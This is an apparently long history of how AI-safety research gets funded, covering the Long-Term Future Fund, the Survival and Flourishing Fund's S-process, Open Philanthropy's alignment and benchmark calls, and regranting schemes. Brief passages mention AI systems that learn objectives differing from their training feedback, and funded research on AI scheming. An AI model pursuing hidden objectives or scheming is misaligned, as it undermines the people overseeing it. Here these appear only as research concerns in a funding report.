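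The managers promised decisions by 31 March on all applications received by 15 February, and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. On that schedule, someone who applied on the last day would wait at most 44 days for a decision and about 74 for the money. The form stayed open, but applications after that date would go into the next round, probably a few months later. If that round had closed in mid-June and followed the same timetable, someone who applied on 16 February would have waited over five months, until the end of July, for a decision. Urgent applications could be fast-tracked, but had to meet a substantially higher bar.

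Which system is worse depends on the applicant. Someone who has just finished a training programme and has rent due next month needs a quick decision, and a round can easily come too late. But someone choosing between a grant and a job offer may prefer a definite date in six weeks to an answer that usually comes in four weeks but might take six months.

### More applications than time or money

By 2023 the fund was making around 250 grants a year with about one and a half full-time-equivalent staff. It still promised on its website to reply within eight weeks, and typically within four. In the discussion that Zhang hosted, one critic wrote that a fund that couldn't meet its own deadlines perhaps wasn't the alternative to Open Philanthropy that the field needed.

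The managers accepted that they had set false expectations, but one doubted that they were slower than Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another blamed a fivefold increase in the number of grants over one to two years. The critic replied that this was enough time to adapt. A commenter with experience of ordinary charity fundraising guessed that even a two-month wait would be shorter than at about 80 per cent of foundations. The guess suggests that applicants in this field had come to expect unusual speed.

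The fund's money problems began in November 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. More people applied, each decision became harder because rejected applicants had fewer other sources of funding, and the aftermath kept at least one manager extremely busy. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about that much each month. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants they wanted to make, and did not tell every applicant affected. One manager thought the fund should return to rounds if it couldn't hire a full-time chair within a few months.

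The shortage came while the fund was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied between 40 and 45 per cent of its money in 2022 and was Bergal's main employer. EA Funds wanted small projects to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their future funding. For six months Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with matching, adding $2 for each $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million from other donors, which matching brought to $3.3 million. This met the immediate need, but two-thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

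The fund also published less about its grants over time. Its early reports explained many grants at length, and donors valued them. As applications grew, Bergal stopped requiring such reports, moved most grants to a database with short descriptions and let recipients opt out of publication. In the 16 months to April 2023, 52 recipients of a combined $1.41 million opted out. Bergal thought publishing less was worth it to make more good grants, but acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree.

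Publishing detailed reports may have made the fund more cautious. Some of the grants in the April 2019 report had drawn heavy criticism, and in 2020 a reader suggested that the managers had since drifted towards grants that looked sensible to outsiders. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards safer choices and thought the fund had lost a lot of expected value as a result. Gleave disagreed that the fund was too cautious, and said that about twice as many people complained that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little. Karnofsky had avoided this problem by not expecting to justify every grant in writing, but he had one main donor to convince, while the Long-Term Future Fund asked the public for money.

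### A broad fund that mostly paid for AI work

The fund presented itself in its name and on its website as supporting work on the long-term future in general, with AI and pandemics as the main examples. In 2020 a donor sorted its grants by cause and found that over half the money had gone to AI, about 19 times the $114,000 that had gone to pandemics in five grants. Open Philanthropy, by comparison, had spent about $1.50 on AI for each dollar on biosecurity. The donor wanted the fund to say plainly that it gave priority to AI and explain why.

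Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, replied that few people applied with projects on pandemics, and that removing the word from the website would reduce the number further. Gleave said he was about equally keen on extra work in either field, but that many of the biosecurity applications proposed only to raise awareness. The donor pointed out that most of the managers had backgrounds in AI and doubted that waiting for applications was a good way to find biosecurity projects. This is a fair criticism of open applications in general, because the applicants choose the topics, and who applies depends on who has heard of the fund and whom it has funded before.

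The managers became more open about this. When they announced the 2025 round, they told applicants that the clear majority of funded projects would probably concern AI. An applicant working on other catastrophic risks still complained that the fund never seemed to support such projects and was wasting people's time. A manager confirmed that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare but didn't want to rule them out.

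The managers discussed using a themed call to attract different proposals but did not describe ever running one. In 2020 Gleave suggested publishing a list of projects the fund would like to see, or approaching people in particular fields, but said the managers didn't have time. By 2023 EA Funds was presenting its open form as an advantage over "narrow requests for proposals", because anyone could propose an idea that no funder had thought to request. It was also planning a separate programme of active grantmaking, starting with information security, and expected Open Philanthropy to pay for it at first.

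## 2019 to 2026: The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its recommenders

By 2023 a single manager judged most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which manager the chair picked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also takes open applications, but about a dozen people consider each one, and any of them can get it funded. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million that Jaan Tallinn had donated to another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded that nonprofit, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped devise its method, the S-process. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications, while donors decide on the grants and pay for them.

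### How the S-process divides the money

Applicants choose their own projects and fill in one form. For each round, SFF and the donor invite a group of recommenders, who read applications, write notes and sometimes call the applicants. Each recommender then states how much they value each additional dollar to an applicant, by giving a value for the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. They can also adjust the shape of the curve between those two points. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures.

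The donor fills in similar curves for the recommenders, stating how much each further dollar directed by a given recommender is worth. Software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step it finds the recommender whose next dollar the donor values most, and gives the money to the applicant that this recommender values most. It then updates everyone's values, because the applicant now has more money and needs the next dollar less.

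Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, have $300,000 each, and the software moves $100,000 at a time. They give these values:

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada on X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ada on Y | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben on Z | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben on X | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Ada goes first and gives $100,000 to X. Ben values a second $100,000 for X at 5 and a first $100,000 for Z at 9, so he gives to Z. Ada then gives $100,000 to Y, which she values at 8, and Ben gives Z a second $100,000, which he values at 7. On her last turn, Ada values a second $100,000 at 6 for X and 3 for Y, so she gives to X. Ben values a third $100,000 at 4 for Z and 1 for X, so he gives to Z. X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

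If Ben had been the only recommender, he would have given X $100,000 and Z $200,000. Because Ada gave to X, the money Ben would have given X went to Z instead. If neither had known about the other's grants, X would have received $300,000, though neither thought the last $100,000 would do much good.

The order matters when the steps are this large. If Ben goes first, each applicant gets $200,000. The actual software allocates about $1,000 at a time, so Ada and Ben would split the cost of X's second $100,000. X would get $200,000, Y $150,000 and Z $250,000 whoever went first.

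Ada's 10 and Ben's 9 are on separate scales because the software compares each recommender's values only with that recommender's other values. Ada would therefore gain nothing by multiplying all of hers by a hundred. The donor's curves determine how much she can direct. If Tallinn trusted Ada much more than Ben, and his curves let her direct $500,000 and Ben $100,000, X would get $300,000, Y $200,000 and Z $100,000.

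Recommenders can still gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose Ada knows Ben's list and pretends to want both steps for Y before any for X. Ben then pays for X's first step, and Ada uses her last turn to pay for its second. Every applicant ends up with $200,000, an outcome worth 27 to Ada by her real values, compared with 24 if she had been honest. Recommenders learn about each other's views because they discuss the applications before the figures become final. The main protection is that the donor can read their notes, watch recordings of their discussions and give less weight to anyone who seems to be manipulating the process.

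In the 2025 round, Tallinn could make final adjustments to the grant amounts, and donors can still make grants that were not endorsed through the process.

### Why a donor would want recommenders who disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system generally favours things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that every recommender is excited to fund, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. Karnofsky had also distrusted compromise among many people, but his solution was to let the best-informed person decide. The S-process lets several people decide separately, so the donor doesn't have to know in advance who is best informed about each applicant.

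In 2020, an application to the Long-Term Future Fund that one manager loved could fail because another manager's low score pulled down the average. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, a recommender who dislikes an application can give it nothing and try to persuade the others not to fund it, but cannot stop them. The 2025 list marks a grant with one asterisk if one recommender wanted to disown it publicly, and with two if at least two did. It recommends $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and marks the grant with two asterisks.

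MIRI, whose research Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge, also did well under this system. In the 2025 round, the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a specialised panel, gave it $1,561,000. The six on the Main Track, who included two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, gave it only $46,000. Ties like these to grantees are hard to avoid when a donor wants recommenders who know a small field well.

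SFF has slightly moderated its preference for enthusiasts. In 2025 it added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose values are the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' values. This simulated recommender directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total. Applicants that many people quite liked seem to have benefited most. The research lab FAR.AI, for example, was due $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender. FAR.AI would not necessarily have received $676,000 less without it, because some human recommenders may have moved their money elsewhere once the simulated recommender had funded FAR.AI, as with Ada and Ben.

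Delegation also saves the donor time. In a job advertisement in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the company that builds the software described its purpose as making it easier for philanthropists to hand grantmaking discussions to trusted advisers. But in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2022) reported $22 million in grants for 2021 and wrote that the S-process alone could not handle the amount he might need to report for another project. At the time, SFF was distributing under $20 million a year.

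### Speculation grants as the entry ticket

Speculation grants were originally meant for applicants who could not wait six to eight months for a round to finish. They now also affect who gets into the round. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must receive one no later than two weeks after the deadline, although a recommender can occasionally add an application without one.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This is not an applicant's chance of getting one, because the figure mostly excludes applicants who were turned away at the first stage.

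Speculators, the people who make these grants, can lose influence by choosing badly. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, a speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends $50,000 for an institute, leaving $150,000. If the recommenders in the next S-process round recommend a larger sum, Tallinn pays the difference. If they recommend less, the institute keeps the $50,000. In the 2025 round, the recommenders thought the Center for AI Safety should get $289,000, but it had already received $433,911.

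The round also determines what happens to the speculator's budget. SFF uses the recommenders' values to compare the $50,000 with the most valuable dollars granted in the round. Suppose the $50,000 was worth $33,000 of those dollars. Tallinn chooses a total to add to all the speculators' budgets, divided in proportion to the value of their grants. If he adds $3 for every $1 of value, the speculator gets $99,000 and now has $249,000 to direct. Speculators don't receive this money personally, since the budget only records how far SFF plans to follow their advice.

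The speculation grants programme grows if Tallinn's total is larger than the speculation grants under review. Its combined budgets rose from $4 million at the start to about $20 million by February 2025.

Most grantmakers never get a score, so this is an unusual way to hold them to account. But the score measures whether a later group of evaluators agrees with the speculator, not whether the institute did anything useful with the money. A speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has an incentive to guess what the next recommenders will like. SFF points out that speculators may spend on unpopular ideas if they accept a smaller budget afterwards. But speculators also control entry to the round, so an idea that looks unlikely to impress the recommenders may never reach them.

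Five of the nine recommenders publicly named in 2025 are also on SFF's public list of speculators. For recommenders who are also speculators, the software leaves out their values when it scores their own grants.

### Matching pledges

From 2025, SFF let applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The applicant chooses the rate and the deadline. At a rate of 2, Tallinn pays $2 for each outside dollar, so an organisation with a $100,000 pledge must raise $50,000 to claim it all. At 0.25, the lowest rate allowed, it must raise $400,000.

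SFF intends matching pledges to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on one source. Applicants had a reason to accept the extra risk, because the software raised their evaluations to reflect the outside money a pledge would require. The 2025 round included 29 pledges worth $8.8 million, and the recipients had to raise about $15.4 million to collect them in full. Four organisations that had chosen the lowest matching rate had to raise over $9 million of that. One was the Centre for the Governance of AI, which needed nearly $2.8 million from others to claim its $696,000.

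A low rate suits an organisation that already has generous supporters. If they would have given the money anyway, the pledge brings in nothing new from them, and the organisation has easily improved its evaluation. A group with few other donors, on the other hand, might take a pledge and be unable to collect it. Smaller groups could reduce that risk by choosing a higher rate. One foundation that chose a rate of 3 needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

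### How Tallinn's priorities enter an open process

Tallinn publishes a statement of his priorities to guide each round, but recommenders may support applications outside them. He has more influence through his choice of recommenders and the weight he gives them. Since 2024 SFF has divided recommenders into tracks. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to use AI that protect individual liberties and prevent concentrations of power. Fairness Track recommenders consider who benefits from AI, who has a say in governing it, and monopolies in its development. Applicants can flag a proposal for either track or both.

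The 2025 results differed greatly from the plan.

| Who directed the money in 2025 | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six recommenders | $6M to $12M | $15.0M |
| Freedom Track, three recommenders | $2M to $4M | $14.0M |
| Fairness Track, three recommenders | $2M to $4M | $1.8M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | No figure | $3.6M |

The three Freedom Track recommenders directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track and over three times the top of their planned range. They also funded work on other subjects. Recommenders read applications from every track, and SFF said they crossed the boundaries so much that the division had become less meaningful. Applications that mentioned neither theme received $18.9 million, more than half the total. A track therefore works more like adding recommenders who care about a theme, and who can fund whatever they like, than like a call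 for proposals on that theme.

Some of the themes do appear in the grants. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists preserving self-governing territories among the Freedom Track's aims, so that different places can try different rules for technology. A funder looking only for AI safety research would probably not have asked for this. That year's results include $250,000 to Pronomos Capital Management for work that includes education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions.

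For 2026 SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each, to support work that earlier rounds had tended to miss. These rounds are much closer to requests for proposals. Applicants fill in an extra form, and only recommenders chosen for their knowledge of the theme read the applications, so the money cannot go to other subjects as it did in the tracks. Applicants still design their own projects, which need not involve AI, although the organisers gave AI-related reasons for all three themes. For example, they suggested that how people treat animals now may influence how AI systems later treat sentient beings. SFF expected to announce these grants by the end of November, and by mid-November it had published only the Main Round results.

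In 2024 SFF also used the S-process for a much narrower subject, in a separate round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features built into AI chips that would let others check or limit how people use them. The round distributed $4.1 million, slightly more than planned. In the same year SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. SFF's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, now offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI labs would check each other for security risks before releasing a model. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it. Most of SFF's money goes through an open application form, but Tallinn has several ways to fund specific work.

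### The rounds from 2019 to 2026

The table gives the totals for S-process rounds, with two rounds added together in each year from 2020 to 2024.

| Year | SFF's estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1M to $2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M to $4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M to $22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M to $18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M to $31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M to $19M | $24.0M |
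| 2025 | $10M to $20M | $34.9M |
| 2026, Main Round only | $14M to $28M | $63.6M |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time, with its own recommenders and Tallinn as its largest funder. Some later totals include matching pledges that recipients may not manage to claim.

Every round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimate, so applicants should probably treat the published range as a minimum. Donors don't have to commit to a fixed sum at the start, and can give more or hold money back once they see what the recommenders have found. Tallinn publicly pledged to give at least a certain amount each year from 2020 to 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*). His minimum for 2021 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million, including $1.9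 million to organisations that make grants themselves, among them the Long-Term Future Fund.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates, from the websites of all 89 recommended organisations, that $29.4 million of the $34.2 million in the 2025 round, or 86 per cent, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to subjects including fertility, forecasting and mathematics. Some organisations work in several areas, but even the lowest estimate for AI was $28.2 million. The analysis suggests that earlier rounds were more varied and that many grantees have since moved into AI, but it did not examine those years in the same depth. SFF's funding became concentrated in AI despite its open application form and broad mission, as did the Long-Term Future Fund's.

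The total nearly doubled in 2026 because of a second donor. The 115 awards on SFF's list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Tallinn's share was about the same size as the whole 2025 round.

The two donors' grants to the same organisation often differ widely. The research group Dovetail was due $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies was due $2.7 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. Donors can weight the recommenders differently, so they may have trusted different people. But one donor's gift also reduces the value of the other's next dollar, and the figures can't show what either would have given alone.

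The largest combined award, nearly $3.7 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, is a speculator in SFF's speculation grants programme, which he helped to design. SFF has not named the recommenders alongside these awards, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how much a familiar reputation helps an applicant.

### What "general support" means here

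All 89 recommendations in 2025 and all 115 awards in 2026 are for general support. Slightly fewer than half of the 2026 awards are described only as "general support". The others also name what the money supports, usually because it passes through another charity. For example, "General support of AI Safety Camp" identifies the programme for the charity that receives the money.

This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, lets SFF give individuals open-ended funding, which had been difficult for the Long-Term Future Fund. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $258,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure for "General support of research led by John Wentworth", the researcher whose open-ended request the Long-Term Future Fund had passed to a private donor. But SFF doesn't fund people directly, so an individual must find a sponsor before applying, and a student who needs $5,000 to learn about AI safety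 is unlikely to have one.

Recipients must also publish any intellectual property as open source by default, with exceptions for things such as tamper-evident components that would be less secure if everyone knew how they worked. A few awards are fairly specific, such as the one to Apollo Research for "AI scheming and governance work", but that phrase describes what Apollo proposed rather than a subject SFF chose in advance.

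Grantees can't count on the money for long, because SFF has no separate route for renewals. They fill in the same form again and will probably face different recommenders, who may judge them differently. But three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again the next year, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

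Eight recipients were due over $1 million each in the 2025 round. Three of them, MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and RAND's technology and security centre, received no award of their own in the 2026 Main Round. They may not have applied, or may no longer have needed the money. Still, an organisation planning a three-year research programme would be unwise to hire staff assuming that such a grant will be repeated. Open Philanthropy's early grants reflected less variety of judgement but gave recipients more certainty, since several ran for three years or longer.

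### A dozen people and not enough time

SFF asks recommenders to skim every application that has a speculation grant and lets them choose which to evaluate properly, because, SFF says, their time is limited. Spending just two hours on each of the 115 successful applications in 2026 would have taken one person 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks, not counting the unsuccessful ones.

Skimming does less harm in the S-process than in a system where everyone has to vote. If one of twelve recommenders reads an application closely and likes it, the other eleven can skim it without hurting its chances. But if all twelve skim it and put it aside, it gets nothing, however good the work is. A recommender who skims also sees mainly what applicants say about themselves, so a clear writer with a recognisable theory of how AI might go wrong has an advantage over an equally good researcher who explains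 the work badly. A speculator's grant can help such a researcher, but the speculators have read the same application.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had decided to fund, so that other donors could fill the remaining gaps. A donor who follows the list saves the work of an investigation but relies on the same twelve recommenders.

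## 2021 to 2024: The first alignment calls and the Future Fund's trial of three modes

Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which leaves the choice of subject to applicants and recommenders, Open Philanthropy chose the subject itself in 2021, when it issued its first call for research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. The call was one of several open programmes it started around then. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger contrasted these programmes with the funder's usual searching and networking, and hoped they would turn up strong projects that staff would otherwise have missed.

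In August 2021 Open Philanthropy posted a draft of the call on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked for comments. It was willing to change almost anything in the draft, but was unlikely to add or remove research directions.

### Four directions for deep learning

Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the research case for the call, were worried about advanced AI built from large neural networks. Developers might train such a network by rewarding behaviour that people judged to be good. This could fail if the work became too hard for people to judge. A network could also learn an objective that fitted the feedback during training, then competently pursue something else in a new situation.

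Applicants had to propose work in one of four directions: measuring these risks and forecasting how they would grow, finding better ways to give human feedback on difficult tasks, interpretability, or making AI systems truthful and honest. Interpretability means working out what a network is computing internally. Truthful systems avoid saying false things, and honest systems accurately report what they believe.

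Anyone could apply by 10 January 2022 for up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's language models. It planned to tell applicants by late February whether they had passed the first stage and to make final decisions by late March. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy said it would not renew the grants, although it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones.

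The result was $14,459,002 in recommended grants in April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Of the 24 recipients it named, 19 worked at universities, counting the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, one worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, and four had no institution listed. If the list was complete, the average was about $600,000 each. Good Ventures' version, published under the same title (2022) and updated in May 2025, gives a total of $16,604,737. It replaces the four people without institutions with four more university researchers, so all but one of its recipients are at universities.

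These grantees were very different from MIRI or OpenAI, and included established machine learning academics such as Dan Klein at Berkeley and Chelsea Finn at Stanford. Open Philanthropy had been disappointed in 2015 that few projects in the Future of Life Institute's competition dealt with deep learning, and this time it made that a requirement. Project grants suited professors better than they would have suited MIRI, because a professor already has a salary and a laboratory and can start on a new subject with money for students and computing. MIRI had to pay its staff regardless of what they were working on.

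Recipients could still receive further funding despite the rule against renewals. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern University another $562,128 so that David Bau, one of the recipients, could continue his research on the inner workings of language models for two more years.

Open Philanthropy continued its other forms of giving. In the same month, it recommended about $1.84 million over five years for eleven more doctoral students in its AI fellowship (Open Philanthropy, 2022). It had recently made a major grant to Redwood Research, a new alignment lab.

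Staff departures partly determined who handled which grants. Ajeya Cotra, who later ran the technical AI safety programme, wrote in October 2023 that three of the programme's staff had left in 2021, including Nick Beckstead, who had started the call. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants, such as Redwood's, while Bergal handled smaller ones, including the call and the doctoral fellowship. Cotra put the programme's grants for 2022 at around $25 million, which would mean the call accounted for more than half of that year's money.

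### Three modes side by side

Beckstead went on to lead the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the founders of FTX, which opened in late February 2022. Its main aim that year was to test ways of giving away large sums. It ran an open call and a regranting programme, and its staff made grants to projects they found themselves. By mid-June, according to the FTX Future Fund (2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

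| Mode | Grants | Sum | Average | Of which AI | The fund's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26M to $27M | $380,000 | 15 grants, $5M | Fine, but took too much staff time |
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 60 grants, $11M | The mode it was most excited about |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 grant, $5M | As good as expected, but hard to expand |

The open call lasted three weeks and brought in over 1,700 applications. The fund published lists of its interests and of projects it would like to see, and publicised them on Twitter. It hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs who sympathised with its aims but had never worked on them. Few applied, and most of the applications it liked were from people already in its fields or in the effective altruism community. Exceptions included Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, who received $1.5 million to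 work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

The staff promised most applicants an answer within 14 days and largely managed it, but the call took about twice as long as they had hoped. First reviewers scored each application out of ten. About 20 per cent scored 6 or more, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those, or roughly 60 of the 69 grants. Applications scoring just below 6 therefore produced very few grants, yet the staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases. They thought they would spend less time on these next time and rely more on outside reviewers.

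For regranting, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on how much they granted and how good the grants were, judged partly by whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

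The staff thought they would not have known about most of the regrants without the regrantors. They also thought that about 80 per cent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. Regrantors therefore seem to have been useful mainly for finding projects. Small grants like those to students were a small part of the money, since eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. These included $5 million to Ought, a lab that was building a research assistant from language models. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

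The staff-led grants, which included about $14 million in general support for the Centre for Effective Altruism, went roughly as expected. Staff had assumed beforehand that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and they saw no way to greatly expand this kind of grantmaking.

This comparison was unusually candid, but it can't show which mode worked best. The fund had been open for less than four months, too short a time for any project to produce much. The staff were judging whether the grants still looked sensible to them. The modes also reached different people. Strangers answered the open call, regrantors mostly found grantees through their own networks, and the staff wrote large cheques to organisations they already knew. The fund partly randomised who got a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants, but it did not randomly assign applicants to modes.

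The fund's figures for staff time have a similar problem. It found that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but a commenter asked whether this included the hours the regrantors spent. Leaving those hours out would make regranting look more efficient than it was. Only about $20 million of the $132 million went to AI, which means much of the evidence is about other causes.

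Another reader suggested ways to get better evidence, such as comparing, a few years later, projects just above the funding line with rejected ones just below it. The fund planned a more systematic review of regranting from October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month.

### Less money and a narrower call

FTX's collapse removed one of the field's largest funders and left its grantees looking for replacements. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future, including those for AI safety. It said it would leave its calls open but hold off on evaluating most applications. It also said it would honour its existing commitments, keep making some urgent grants, and consider people who had lost funding promised by FTX alongside its other opportunities.

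Open Philanthropy ended the pause in January 2023 and raised its bar for funding. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) explained that more projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and that Meta's stock, the source of Moskovitz's wealth, had fallen. Open Philanthropy expected to fund a smaller share of applicants and to give some grantees less than before. The Long-Term Future Fund also ran short of money soon afterwards.

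The shortage of staff time lasted longer. Cotra started making grants in October 2022, and almost at once she was working full-time on what she called "FTXFF bailout grants", until about late January. In October 2023 she wrote that she had been the only person working mainly on technical AI safety until the week before. She hadn't had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety. The 2021 call had funded such academics, but no one was free to run another, so the programme had gone back to finding grants through its own contacts.

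In November 2023, the team, with Max Nadeau as its second member, opened a call for benchmarks of AI agents. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can act as well as answer questions. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would show how close agents were to doing consequential real-world work. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, and asked applicants to submit a short expression of interest first.

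Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others thought this was hype. Existing tests could not settle this because most of them checked whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy hoped that high scores on a better benchmark would make sceptics take the risks seriously and low scores would reassure worried people.

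A strong proposal had to have three qualities, which Open Philanthropy called the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, meaning that the tasks closely resembled real work, so a game needed a much better justification than a professional task. The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, typically something that would take a human expert at least a few hours. Finally, scores had to rise along a continuous scale, for example through partial credit, so that the benchmark could give some warning before agents succeeded completely. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept a benchmark of only ten or twenty tasks to get these qualities, even if each task cost thousands of dollars to run.

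In 2021 the funder had named four subjects and left applicants to decide what to produce. Now it also required a specific product: a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. It excluded work on building better agents, on whether agents refuse harmful requests, and on AI systems' values. The narrower call was probably easier for a small team to run, since the team could quickly turn down anything that didn't fit. But an alignment researcher with a good idea about values had nothing to apply for.

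Open Philanthropy issued a second call at the same time, for almost any research on the likely effects of language models. It was much less detailed than the benchmark call and consisted mainly of a list of projects the funder might support, according to a forum post, *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants. It closed the benchmark call in July after making $25 million, as much as Cotra estimated her programme had granted in the whole of 2022. The difference doesn't prove that a detailed call attracts better bids, because benchmarks are expensive and were the higher priority.

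Some of the money went to people who were building agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticised two such awards, including $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. Before opening the call, Open Philanthropy had considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and had decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. The objection applies whoever receives the grants, since developers can use any good test of agents to improve them.

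By early 2025 the call had produced tests that governments used. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had used two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But LAB-Bench was already becoming less useful, because an Anthropic model had matched or beaten human experts in two of its five categories. The call's broader aim was to get experts to agree, but Open Philanthropy began its next call for evaluations by observing that they still disagreed significantly about what language models would be able to do.

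### Lightspeed Grants and faster answers

While Open Philanthropy was short of staff, others tried to give small projects quicker decisions. In June 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants with an initial budget of $5 million. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, drew on his years as a grantmaker and thought that applicants waited months without news, which made it hard to try a small idea quickly or follow up one that had worked. He also complained about "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund an organisation first.

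Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million on a form meant to take one or two hours. Lightcone held weekly sessions for people likely to put off applying. It also arranged a sponsor for applicants without charitable status, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund required them to find their own. Applicants with a good reason to hurry could ask for an answer within 14 days, and the rest would hear within 60.

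About five evaluators used a version of the S-process that handled overlaps differently. The software first works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were giving. If four evaluators each put $1,000 into the same project, the project gets $1,000 in total, and the software returns $750 to each of them to spend on their next choice. It repeats this until almost nothing is left to return, so donors have no reason to wait for each other.

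A reply within 60 days was much faster than a normal S-process round, though slower than the Long-Term Future Fund's typical reply. Most applicants were attracted by the firm limit on how long they would wait. The 14-day answers depended on speculators from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's programme, who funded the grants from their existing budgets, so only a limited number of applicants could get them. The round eventually gave away nearly twice its initial budget.

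### Manifund takes up regranting

A Future Fund regrantor made the offer that began the first funding round of Manifund's parent company, the prediction market Manifold. In May 2023 Manifund's staff met an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's programme and wanted to support something similar, and Manifund agreed to run it. Manifund started with about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from the donor, and 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000.

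Manifund copied the Future Fund's regranting idea but changed some of the rules. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors and had not published their names. Readers of its June update had defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would otherwise pester regrantors and write proposals to suit their known tastes. One of them admitted that secrecy also made favouritism harder to spot. Manifund used volunteer regrantors and published the regrantor, recipient, sum and reasons for every grant. It advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

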